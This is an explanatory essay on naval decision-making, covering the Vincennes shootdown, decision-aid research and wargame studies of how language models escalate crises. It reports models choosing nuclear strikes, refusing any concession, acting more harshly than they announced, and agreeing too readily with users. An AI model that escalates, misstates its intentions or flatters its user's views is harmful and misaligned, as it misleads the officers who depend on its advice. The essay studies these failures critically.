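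Small errors in reading ambiguous signs can add up to a large one, even when each reading looks reasonable by itself. Suppose a watch team starts by giving an approaching aircraft a 10% chance of being an attacker, then sees six signs that are equally likely from an attacker or an airliner. The chance should stay at 10%. But if the team treats each sign as 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5⁶, or about 11, and the 10% becomes 56%.

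The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain had heard the F-14 report and still judged the aircraft no threat, because it wouldn't pass close to his ship, it was emitting no radar signals, and earlier flights had been harmless. He also considered what he knew of the F-14's ability to attack ships, presumably that it was poor. Two of his crew thought it was an airliner carrying pilgrims, though the officer they say they told doesn't remember being told. The comparison isn't quite fair to Rogers, since *Sides* wasn't fighting gunboats and the airliner wasn't flying at it. Even so, it shows that framing is separate from identification, because the captain of *Sides* could correctly judge that the aircraft was no threat even if he was wrong about its type.

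#### Why the crew reported a descent

The tactical information coordinator, who kept the team informed about tracks, repeatedly reported falling altitude in the last half minute and was shouting by the end. His console would have shown the altitude rising. Because the testimony and the tapes disagreed so badly, Fogarty asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. Drawing on their analysis, he concluded that the coordinator, convinced he was watching an F-14, had probably distorted the data unconsciously to fit what he expected. The Department of Defense investigation calls this "scenario fulfillment"; in Klein's terms, the coordinator's frame, his belief that the aircraft was an F-14, changed the data.

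The officer who advised Rogers on air defence repeated the reports without looking at his own console. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He knew and trusted those people. Three other operators also believed the aircraft was descending, but Crowe was not sure they had reached this view independently.

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, puts more weight on the equipment. The large screens could not show altitude, and the consoles gave it as a number without showing whether it was rising. To see a trend during a battle, an operator had to remember an earlier figure and subtract. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with forerunners of Aegis, recalls arguing in the 1970s for a display of how fast altitude was changing, and screaming at his boss about it.

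Ding traces the omission to the way the Navy bought software. RCA wrote a full specification, the Navy reviewed it in one meeting of a few hours, and the company then designed, built and tested the system in sequence. By the time sailors first used it, big changes had become too expensive. The General Accounting Office, which audits government programs for Congress, also criticised the Navy's tests of Aegis, in which crews could often guess when and from which direction a target would come. The auditors finished their interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight didn't affect them. But their criticism was about testing, and the account of the missing altitude display rests largely on Jaffe's memory.

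Radio warnings from *Vincennes* give Ding's argument some support. They gave the airliner's altitude as 4,000 feet at 06:49, 7,000 at 06:51, and then 9,000 and 10,000 at 06:52. A simple graph of these figures would have made the climb obvious. The tapes also record an operator pressing the same request button more than 20 times because a colleague hadn't completed an authorisation. That could reflect a clumsy interface or the colleague's inexperience, which Fogarty also noted.

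Two less psychological explanations are possible. Fogarty allowed that the coordinator might have read out the range, which was certainly falling, and that others might have mistaken it for altitude. Ding relates another theory, that the confusion came from a change of track number. *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner as 4474, then adopted the number 4131 from *Sides*, and 4474 was soon assigned to an American aircraft far to the southeast. An operator who asked for 4474 would have received that aircraft's data instead of the airliner's.

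Fogarty found no crossover between tracks, meaning that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. That doesn't settle whether somebody called up the old number. The tapes show that one operator called it up for five seconds at 06:52 and saw an aircraft flying at 448 knots, close to the speed that two of the crew later remembered for the airliner. This might explain the wrong speed, but it explains the descent less well, because the tapes don't show the coordinator calling up that number.

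The frame and the display probably both contributed. People who have to subtract to read a display will make mistakes, and a crew that expects an attack is unlikely to question a mistake that fits that expectation. But the false descent matters less than most retellings suggest. *Vincennes* announced at 06:51 that it intended to fire, well before anyone told Rogers the aircraft was diving. Crowe doubted that the altitude reports were decisive, while Crist thought the last one might have been. Rogers had held his fire at 20 miles, so he may still have been open to persuasion.

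The interpretation of the aircraft as a threat persisted after the airliner was shot down. The crew reported afterwards that their target had been at 7,800 feet and descending. Fogarty found that this figure, as the air control supervisor remembered it, matched the altitude of the wreckage 33 seconds after the missiles struck. Crowe's first public account also described the aircraft as diving and outside its air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times pointed out in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

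### What the Navy learned about its officers

The *Stark* and *Vincennes* incidents led the Navy to start a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Before designing anything to help officers, its researchers wanted to know how officers assess a situation. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes a study of 14 real incidents involving command-level officers on Aegis cruisers. Of the 183 decisions the analysts found in these incidents, 103 were about what was going on.

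In about 87% of those 103 assessments, the officers matched features, recognising the situation because it resembled one they already knew. In the other 13%, they built a story to link incomplete or seemingly conflicting facts, much as jurors do with the evidence in a trial. When choosing what to do, the officers recognised a suitable action in 95% of the cases and compared several options in only 5%.

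Recognition is fast and usually works, or experienced officers wouldn't rely on it. It fails when an unfamiliar situation looks like a familiar one, as when the crew of *Vincennes* mistook an airliner that had left a military airfield late, during a gun battle, for a fighter. Building a story to explain events is slower and isn't necessarily safer. The crew had a coherent but false story, in which a patrol plane to the west was guiding the fighter toward them to support the gunboats.

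In *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins and Kowalski (1993) report laboratory trials that put ten teams through simulated encounters in the Persian Gulf. They counted 148 errors. The most common, with 33 cases, was losing the tactical picture, and more than half of those cases came from a single scenario. The encounters had no definite ending. The aircraft flew away, as they usually do in real encounters, so nobody could judge whether a team had read the pilot's intent correctly.

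A ship can make an aircraft reveal more about itself. It can change course to see whether the aircraft follows, or fire a flare to make sure the pilot knows the ship is there. Only one of the ten teams in these trials tried a turn, and most waited for data without using several of the available methods.

In a later baseline study, six pairs of officers played captain and tactical action officer, and on average took only half of the actions their rules of engagement required. Hutchins and colleagues blamed limited memory and attention. With 11 to 14 suspicious contacts in 25 minutes, officers forgot which aircraft they had warned and how it had responded.

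### The 1996 prototype

The researchers then built a six-part display for the captain and the tactical action officer, which Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*. It included a summary of a contact's current data, with the software's assessment of whether the contact was a threat. A graph showed how the contact's altitude, speed, course and range had changed, which the crew of *Vincennes* had to work out for themselves. Another panel listed the planned responses and the range at which each would still be useful. The display also listed all contacts in order of urgency and compared a contact's behaviour with what was normal for threats and for harmless aircraft.

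The sixth part, called "basis for assessment", dealt with framing. Hutchins and colleagues cite research showing that people form a few hypotheses from early data and find it hard to add more, even when new data contradict them. Trained naval officers showed the same tendency in air-defence experiments. For each possible conclusion, the panel therefore listed the evidence for it, the evidence against it, and what an officer would have to assume to believe it.

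For Flight 655 at 06:52, such a panel might have read like this:

| | Threat | Not a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | Left an airfield with F-14s; heading for the ship; silent; one Mode II reply | Climbing; inside an airway; steady Mode III code |
| Evidence against | Climbing; no fighter radar; Mode II reply not repeated | Silent; no airliner due to leave at that time |
| Assumptions | The pilot is using a civil code as cover and will dive later | The flight is late; its crew can't hear the warnings; the Mode II reply came from elsewhere |

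The bottom row is the useful one. Every assumption on the right now looks correct, and at least one was easy to check. An officer who saw "the flight is late" written down might have asked whether any flight was due out of Bandar Abbas that morning. The identification supervisor did check the airline schedule when the track appeared, but only for a flight at that minute.

The panel used a fixed set of conclusions, threat or non-threat, so it could not include the possibility that a pilot had come to harass the ship or test its reactions. Somebody also had to decide what counted as evidence. If the software had attributed the Mode II reply to the airliner without checking, the panel would have displayed the crew's mistake as a fact under "evidence for".

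#### The test

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) tested the prototype on eight teams of expert Navy officers, who used their existing system either alone or with the prototype. With the prototype, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early, took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats, and talked significantly less to clarify the tactical situation.

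This is good evidence that the whole display helped, but weaker evidence about framing, because the teams had all six parts at once. A list of contacts in order of urgency could by itself have produced the earlier identifications, and a panel that reminds officers when to take each defensive action could easily have increased the number they took. Neither result shows that anybody dropped a mistaken frame because of the evidence in the sixth panel. To show that, the researchers would have needed encounters in which the obvious first reading was wrong and the correct one was known.

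The fall in clarifying talk suggests that the display saved the officers time and attention, but not that they used either to judge what the pilot intended. To show that, researchers would have to find more discussion of the pilot's intent, or better judgments about it. Some clarifying questions also test a frame. On *Vincennes*, "Are you sure he's descending?" would have counted as clarifying talk, and the crew would have benefited from more questions like it.

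### Software that argues back

The 1996 panel showed the evidence, but officers had to notice the conflict themselves. Software could also look for facts that contradict what the crew has decided. When someone labels a track "F-14", the software would work out what should follow if the label were true, and check whether it does.

That would have been fairly simple on *Vincennes*. Aegis was querying nearby aircraft once a minute in several IFF modes, including Mode II. If an F-14 with its transponder on answers nine in ten such queries, the chance of it missing three in a row is one in 1,000. By 06:53 the software could have displayed "F-14 label rests on one reply, not repeated". The crew might have explained this away by deciding that the pilot had switched the transponder off, but somebody would have had to say so aloud, and someone else could have disagreed.

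This method requires only a list of what each label implies, not an understanding of intent. It could not have helped a staff facing the twelve warships, because nobody can list in advance everything that a blockade implies. A language model could try to help by using the staff's reports and current view to draft the best case for a different view, then naming the one observation that would most help the staff decide between the two. A fleet headquarters has time for this, and most staffs would welcome the help.

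A model that reads the same intelligence warnings and standing orders as the crew may begin with the same frame. On *Vincennes*, a model that had read the July 4 warnings could have argued very persuasively that the aircraft was an F-14. A model would do better if it first saw the sensor data without the labels people had added, and wrote down its explanations before seeing the crew's.

Most challenges could also be false alarms, because wrong frames, like missiles, are probably rare. If a crew's frame is wrong in one encounter out of 50, and the software challenges 90% of wrong frames and 20% of right ones, only about one challenge in twelve is justified. At that rate, a challenge can still be worth making if it takes five seconds to answer, such as a request to read the altitude twice, but probably not if the crew has to read a paragraph of argument in the last minute before firing.

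A fair trial of such software would therefore need encounters like both the *Stark*'s and the *Vincennes*'s. The captain of the *Stark* also kept his first frame, which was that the aircraft was harmless. Software that only urged restraint would look excellent in a trial made up only of airliners running late, but it would endanger the next crew to meet a real attacker.

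## Escalation: judging how an adversary will read a response

A captain who judges an approaching aircraft correctly still has to respond to it, and the other side then has to judge the response. A mistake in either judgment can lead to escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, even if nobody wants it.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

In *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context*, Panter describes how a government could escalate deliberately by sending ships with no crew and no means of recall to run a blockade. The blockading navy would have to fire first or let them through, and the government that sent them could no longer back down.

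Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but the other finds the act more threatening than the first expected. Panter, a former US Navy officer, gives the example of small underwater drones that carry sonar but no weapons. A navy might spread them widely because they seem harmless. A rival might fear that the drones are finding its ballistic missile submarines, which it relies on to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and might consider launching the missiles before it loses them.

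Accidental escalation starts with an act that nobody in authority intended. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) built a wargame around such an accident, in which an American AI-enabled weapon misfires near Taiwan and kills members of China's maritime militia. Some real cases are hard to classify, such as that of the *Vincennes*, whose captain meant to fire but did not intend to shoot down an airliner.

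### How the other side reads a move

An adversary sees an act but not the reason for it. In the US Department of Defense's *Amphibious Warfare Simulation* (2014), the Chinese team moved its DF-31 nuclear missiles out of their garrison to keep them safe. The American team took this as a signal of resolve and sent ballistic missile submarines to sea. The Chinese team later deployed its own missile submarines as a deliberate signal, but the American team received no intelligence about them.

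A staff planning to use the sonar drones would therefore have to estimate how its rival will interpret them. Suppose the rival puts the chance of an attack at 5% and thinks such drones are four times as likely to appear before an attack as at other times. Their arrival then raises its estimate to 17%. Under the firing rule given earlier for the unidentified aircraft, if the rival regards a missed attack as nine times as bad as a wrongful strike, its threshold is 10%, and it sinks the ship that launched the drones. If it regards a missed attack as only four times as bad, its threshold is 20%, and it waits.

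Software can do the arithmetic for estimating how a rival will read a response, but all the inputs are guesses about another government's beliefs and fears. The calculation leaves out the staff's actual intention, because the rival doesn't know it.

Moves by autonomous systems are harder to interpret. If an autonomous ship turns toward a frigate, the frigate's captain may be able to attribute the turn to the ship's programming, but Panter points out that this doesn't show whether anyone intended that particular turn, or whether it was a default action or an error. The captain may also be unable to tell whether someone ashore can recall the ship, or whether it has a small crew aboard, out of sight.

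Many naval officers assume that crewless ships reduce the risk of escalation because nobody dies when one is lost. Incidents involving aerial drones offer some support for this. The United States did not retaliate with force when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, or when a Russian fighter broke another drone's propeller over the Black Sea in 2023. Panter doubts that the lesson carries over to ships, partly because a navy that thinks its drones are safe to lose may send them closer to an adversary's coast, where the adversary could take them for the start of an attack.

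Existing agreements for avoiding incidents at sea offer little help with uncrewed vessels. Tom Shugart of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) told Breaking Defense that some require precautions a crewless vessel can't take, such as keeping lookouts, while others cover only crewed vessels. A later CNAS report (2024) proposes confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems to prevent incidents that could inflame tensions between the United States and China.

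### RAND's game with autonomous systems

The research institute RAND explored these problems in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future in which China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to counterbalance it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems.

The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation during the game. Yuna Wong, who led the study, recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage. People died in the game too, and Wong said that it was "a different game after that". The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other without anyone caring.

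Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. An adversary may miss such a signal, because a software setting is even harder to see than a submarine leaving port. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

That conclusion is a judgment from an exploratory study of one wargame. The systems in the game were imagined future ones, so someone had to decide how they would behave. The game shows how machine speed could cause escalation, but not how often it would.

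### Language models in 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) gave language models control of imaginary countries. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. They tested five models from three starting points (no crisis, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

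Each action earned points for severity, from −2 for de-escalation through 4 for posturing to 60 for a nuclear attack. With no crisis at the start, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat chose nuclear attack in roughly 0.2% of their actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose it in about 7%. Because one act of posturing cancels two of de-escalation, a country could make more peaceful moves than aggressive ones and still have a positive score.

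Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a wargame. The experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president while a carrier group faced a crowd of Chinese militia boats. They first set rules of engagement for a new AI weapon. After it misfired, they chose a response to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same game, with 80 games for each configuration.

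GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on ten, and GPT-4o on nine. The differences did not all point toward war. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. However, GPT-3.5 fired at the Chinese boats more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalating the crisis. (It was third, after protecting American lives and the carrier group.)

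About 65% of the expert teams whose first move was to de-escalate chose aggressive actions after the misfire. The figure was 73% for GPT-4, a difference within the margin of error, and 86% for GPT-4o.

All these models are now obsolete. But in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar dangers in 12 newer models, including some designed for reasoning, and better reasoning didn't eliminate the catastrophic choices, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

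### Nuclear crises in 2026

In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally, an accident rule replaced a model's choice with a harsher one, and only that model knew about the accident.

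At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender. When one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action and the accident rule escalated it.

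GPT-5.2 seemed to behave differently under deadlines. It crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne can't fully separate the deadlines from the scenarios they came with, so the difference doesn't prove that time pressure was the cause. Still, a fleet staff that tells a model to get a convoy through a strait by Friday is also giving it a deadline.

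Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* and found much less nuclear use. They posed 151 written scenarios to eight models, varying the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, although the models threatened it in 8% to 22%.

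Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the choice of models can't explain all of the difference. Part of it comes from the length of Payne's games, which averaged about 16 turns. A 2% chance of nuclear use per turn would add up to 28% over a game that long, but GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold in 64% of its games. The rest of the difference presumably comes from things a single question lacks, such as a live opponent, a losing position or the accident rule.

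The models also answered inconsistently, with all five runs agreeing on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

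Their findings apply only to the versions they tested, and the leading laboratories have since released newer ones. A navy choosing software now would have to repeat such tests.

### Should people therefore judge escalation?

Concluding from these games that officers should keep the judgment of escalation for themselves assumes that the models, rather than the games, caused the escalation, that the models would give similar advice in a real crisis, and that people would judge better than the models.

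There is good reason to doubt that the models alone caused the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game in which two nuclear-armed states disputed a border. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. Payne's scenarios also pushed the models toward escalation, at least one of them by stating that an opportunity might not come again.

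League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also let players write their own moves, whereas Payne's offered a menu, so they can't say which difference mattered. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom they cite, blame the training texts, which they think contain far more about coercion than about de-escalation. The cause is still unknown, and to find it League and Dawson propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, changing only the goals and the type of move.

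The language a model is used in can also affect its recommendations. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested models in English and Japanese, and some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary.

None of this should reassure a navy much. Military software always works under instructions, and a fleet staff always has a mission. If an explicit goal is enough to turn a cautious model into an aggressive one, ordinary naval orders could do the same. The games are therefore a strong reason to test the complete system, with its real prompts and typical orders, rather than trust a general reputation for caution.

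Another objection is that games have no real consequences. This affects human players as much as models, and League and Dawson note that wargames push people toward action in a way real life doesn't. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real consequences and didn't mention a simulation, although naming the countries after colours may have revealed it. It is fairer to compare models with people playing the same game, because comparing them with presidents in a real crisis may make the models look worse than they are.

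Few studies fairly compare models with people. Rivera and colleagues say that people in similar games are usually more cautious, but they rely on earlier research for this. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included human players. Lamparth and colleagues did include them and found real differences, but the models they tested are now outdated. Newer work has started to use human behavior as a benchmark. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gives several models the same briefings and options as people in crisis exercises, and *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares how models act in an imagined crisis over Greenland with how states acted in disputes from 1945 to 2015.

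The strongest evidence for human judgment is that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But there have been few serious nuclear crises, and some of the restraint may have been luck, as Payne acknowledges. If there had been 20 such crises, each with a 14% chance of nuclear use, all 20 would still pass without it about 5% of the time. So the record is consistent with a risk that no one would accept. People also come close to disaster in non-nuclear confrontations. In late 2022, Russian aircraft nearly shot down a British surveillance plane with its crew aboard, and Panter does not attribute the incident to a machine.

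Matching human judgments would not prove a model right, either. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) point out in *Integrators at War* that nobody can know what would have happened if a government had decided differently about going to war. The same difficulty arises in scoring a rejected plan, and it applies equally to an admiral's advice.

There are better arguments for keeping people in charge of this judgment. First, an officer with a poor sense of an adversary affects one headquarters, whereas the US Navy could install the same model in all ten of its maritime operations centres, and every copy has the same biases, as League and Dawson note. Second, a model's answer may change when someone asks again, so a staff shouldn't base a decision about war on it. Officers may be inconsistent too, but Jensen and colleagues didn't put their questions to any. Third, as with the unidentified aircraft,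 no prediction can settle how much risk a government should accept.

These arguments support human authority over the decision, but neither they nor the games show that officers are better than current models at predicting how an adversary will react.

### Listing hostile and benign readings

A model could help with that prediction without choosing a response. Before the staff acts, the model could describe how the other side might interpret the move. For instance:

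| Planned move | Harmless reading | Threatening reading | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread sonar drones across a strait | The fleet fears attack submarines | The fleet is finding missile submarines before striking | Keep the drones away from the missile submarines' patrol area |
| Send a crewless supply ship toward a blockade | It will turn back if challenged | Nobody can recall it | Tell the blockading navy who controls the ship |
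| Move nuclear missiles out of their garrison | They are safer elsewhere | The owner is preparing to use them | Announce the reason, or move fewer at once |

The list should also include the possibility that the other side will not notice the move. Either team in the 2014 game could have used such a list. The Americans could have used it to consider why the missiles had moved, and the Chinese to ask whether anyone would see their submarines.

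*Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling* (2022) similarly argues that AI should help players understand how an uncertain or misinformed adversary might see events. The experiments described here offer only indirect evidence on whether this proposal would work.

Some of that evidence is encouraging. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's apparent reluctance to use nuclear weapons. It then forecast only a nuclear demonstration, and GPT-5.2 threatened strategic strikes and won. Claude had identified the danger but left it out when it had to make a single prediction. A list of possible readings would have kept it in front of a human staff. Payne's more dramatic example, in which Gemini forecast a nuclear threat just before all-out war, is weaker evidence because GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, which the accident rule turned into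 all-out war.

Other results suggest that a model might misread people. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had announced to poor self-control, but Claude's notes described it as a strategy. In the 2024 game, it made no significant difference whether Lamparth and colleagues described the simulated players as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. A tool with that weakness would give much the same list for any adversary. Newer models may do better. In a small sample of answers that Jensen and colleagues reviewed, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its no-first-use policy on nuclear weapons.

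A navy could test the idea directly by having one team of officers plan a move and predict how a second team would interpret it, with or without a list from the model. The second team, ideally people who know the adversary well, would write down its interpretation before discussing it with anyone. The prediction could then be scored against that record, whereas nobody can say what the right response to a crisis would have been. The second team might think differently from the real adversary, but the game would still measure how well officers predict another side's interpretation, which none of the nuclear games did for a human staff.

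### A model that agrees with its user

This kind of help could fail if the model tends to agree with whoever is asking. Suppose an American officer believes a rival's missile deployment is a bluff and asks whether it could be one. The model may give a fluent argument that it is. If the rival's staff has a similar model and believes the Americans are bluffing, both sides may grow more confident and less willing to step back.

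None of the experiments above measured whether a model gives way to a real officer who has already stated a view. The nearest evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues, who had models simulate discussions among advisers. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with each other, even when the instructions stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion, which Lamparth and colleagues called "farcical harmony". The discussions were better with GPT-4 and GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5.

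An officer who treats a model's agreement like a colleague's will become overconfident if the model agrees too readily with mistaken views. Suppose the officer is 60% sure that the adversary is bluffing. If a colleague agrees with 90% of the officer's correct views and 30% of the mistaken ones, the colleague's agreement justifies raising that confidence to 82%. If a model agrees with 90% of the correct views and 80% of the mistaken ones, its agreement justifies raising it to only 63%.

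Unstable answers create a similar problem even if the model has no tendency to please. If an answer appears in 20% of runs, an officer who asks up to five times has about a two-in-three chance of seeing it, and may stop asking once it appears. Keeping a record of every answer, including the unwelcome ones, would make this easier to catch.

Before an exercise or a deployment, a staff can test whether the model tends to agree with whatever the officers already think. The staff gives two copies of the model the same reports, but tells one that the officers suspect a bluff and the other that they expect an attack. If each copy supports the view it was given, its support is not evidence of what the adversary intends.

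## Whether the machine should show evidence or recommend an action

Once software has worked out what an aircraft is probably doing, its designers still have to choose what the officer will see. The aircraft that was 42 miles from the ship, flying straight at it in silence, could appear in any of these forms:

| Form | On the screen | Left to the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Course, speed, height, no IFF reply, distance from the airline route | Work out what the aircraft is, what its pilot wants and what to do |
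| Assessment | The same data, with "attack, 0.7" | Judge whether 0.7 is believable and what to do about it |
| Ranked options | Warn again, turn the ship or fire, in order of merit | Check the order and think of anything missing |
| Recommendation | "Fire" | Agree or refuse |

Researchers call the first two status displays and the last two command displays. All four may use the same calculation, but they differ in how much the officer has to think through before acting. An officer who has done that thinking is more likely to notice information the software lacks, such as a distress call ten minutes earlier. The TADMUS prototype mostly showed evidence, with a list of planned responses alongside it.

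Even a plain list of options can mislead. In *The Impact of a Response Management Tool on Air Warfare Tactical Decision*, St. John examined a naval tool that lists responses for an officer to consider. The list is either the same for every aircraft or tailored to the aircraft's type. Tailoring reduces clutter but makes the list depend on the crew identifying the aircraft correctly. If they have labelled an airliner as a fighter, the list may omit the responses suited to an airliner.

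### Aircraft, ice and targets

Crocoll and Coury (1990) made an early comparison of these approaches in a simulated air-defence task, in which people identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. A decision aid gave some participants the aircraft's identity, some a recommended action and some both. When the aid was wrong, performance fell least among those who received only the identity.

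An experiment with airline pilots by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gives a better idea of the size of the damage. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) report in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* that each of the 27 pilots flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator. Ice formed on the wing in eight approaches, on the tail in eight, and not at all in the other four. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display recommending a response. The aids were right 70% of the time.

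Pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% with accurate information from one, and 89% with inaccurate information. Bragg and colleagues don't separate the two displays in these figures. At 70% reliability, the average stall rate would be about 39% (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), worse than with no aid. If the stall rates for accurate and inaccurate information stayed the same, the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the 30% rate without one.

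When either display was wrong, pilots using it did worse than pilots with no aid. This isn't surprising, because "ice on the tail" is already a diagnosis, and a pilot who believes it when it is wrong will respond to the wrong problem. The "F-14" label on *Vincennes* did the same kind of harm without recommending anything. So a navy can't make an aid safe by removing the recommendation if the aid still presents a mistaken conclusion without the evidence behind it.

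Still, the status display led to fewer errors than the command display when the information was wrong. Bragg and colleagues suggest a command display for urgent problems such as a stall, where a pilot must act at once even at some risk of acting wrongly. They favour a status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would do serious harm. That advice works for a cruise missile already identified, where the machine should recommend an action, and for a fleet's plans for next week, where it should show the evidence. It doesn't settle the case of the unidentified aircraft, where the officer has very little time and a wrong action could kill hundreds of people.

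Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) varied both the form of the aid and its reliability. In a simulation of army command and control, eighteen people matched enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. The aid was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other, and it saved time when it was right. At 80% reliability, its mistakes reduced accuracy more when it recommended a decision than when it only organised information. At 60%, both kinds of aid hurt performance when they were wrong. A good record may lead people to check recommendations less, leaving them less prepared for a wrong one.

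### Redirecting a Tomahawk missile

The nearest naval equivalent concerns the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller can redirect in flight. The Navy foresaw strikes with as many as 128 missiles in the air. If a new target appeared, such as an air-defence launcher that had just switched on its radar, someone would have only minutes to choose a missile for it.

Cummings and Guerlain tested whether software should suggest which missile to redirect in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*. Their 64 participants were engineering students who had trained for about an hour and a half and passed a quiz. Each student made one decision with the aid and one without it, using a printed table of missiles and targets that showed how much time remained to redirect each missile. The aid added a circle beside each candidate missile, shaded from white for a poor match to black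 for the best.

Half of the students received a briefing with intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made its first choice wrong. The students decided significantly faster with the aid. The effect was large, with the aid accounting for about 37% of the variation in decision time that other factors in the analysis didn't explain (partial eta squared = 0.374). Wrong recommendations saved as much time as right ones. The aid made no detectable difference to overall accuracy (p = 0.222), but students given a wrong recommendation made more mistakes than those given a right one (p = 0.024).

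The last result is weaker than it looks. Cummings and Guerlain used the McNemar test, which is meant for paired answers, but the students who received right recommendations appear to have been different people from those who received wrong ones. The cases with extra intelligence may also have been harder with or without the aid. A better comparison would have been between students given the wrong recommendation and unaided students given the same intelligence. Cummings and Guerlain say that their accuracy test doesn't establish cause and effect.

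They responded cautiously, planning a prototype in which software would find the missiles that had the right warhead and enough fuel to reach the target, and the controller would choose among them without a recommendation. Cummings describes the later interface, in which a map and a time bar showed where the missiles were, when they would hit and how long their fuel would last. A second display helped the controller choose a missile and handle messages.

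This division seems sensible even if the experiment was weak. Whether a missile has enough fuel is a matter of fact, but the "best" missile may depend on a report that another target will appear in an hour. However, if the filter wrongly excludes a missile, the controller can't tell the resulting empty cell in the table from those correctly left empty.

Cummings and Mitchell found other side effects in a later experiment in which each operator controlled several drones. Some operators received explicit recommendations and could ask outside agencies to delay a target's deadline. They fixated on perfecting the whole schedule when they should have attended to more immediate matters. Another group, whose software would act unless they stopped it, showed signs of automation bias. At low workloads, however, operators' methods changed little as the automation increased.

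### What happens when the automation stops

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments comparing different amounts of automation. They ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and measured how closely that ranking matched people's performance, on a scale from −1 to +1. When the automation worked, people with more of it tended to perform better (+0.51). When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, those who had been using more automation tended to perform worse (−0.34). People using more automation also tended to have poorer situation awareness (−0.29), though this result was barely statistically significant.

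Six of the experiments compared software that analysed information with software that selected an action. The figures for these six were +0.68 when the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the danger is greatest when automation moves from analysis to action, because people who choose their own actions stay more aware of what is going on.

The figure of −0.90 appears to rest on only two experiments, because the other four have no result for manual work after a breakdown. Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, also worked on both experiments. The scale measures how consistently performance falls, so a small drop and a disastrous one can give the same number. A breakdown is also a different problem from a bad recommendation. An officer whose screen goes blank knows that the software has failed but may struggle because they are out of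 practice, while an officer whose screen wrongly displays "fire" may have plenty of practice and not realise that anything is wrong.

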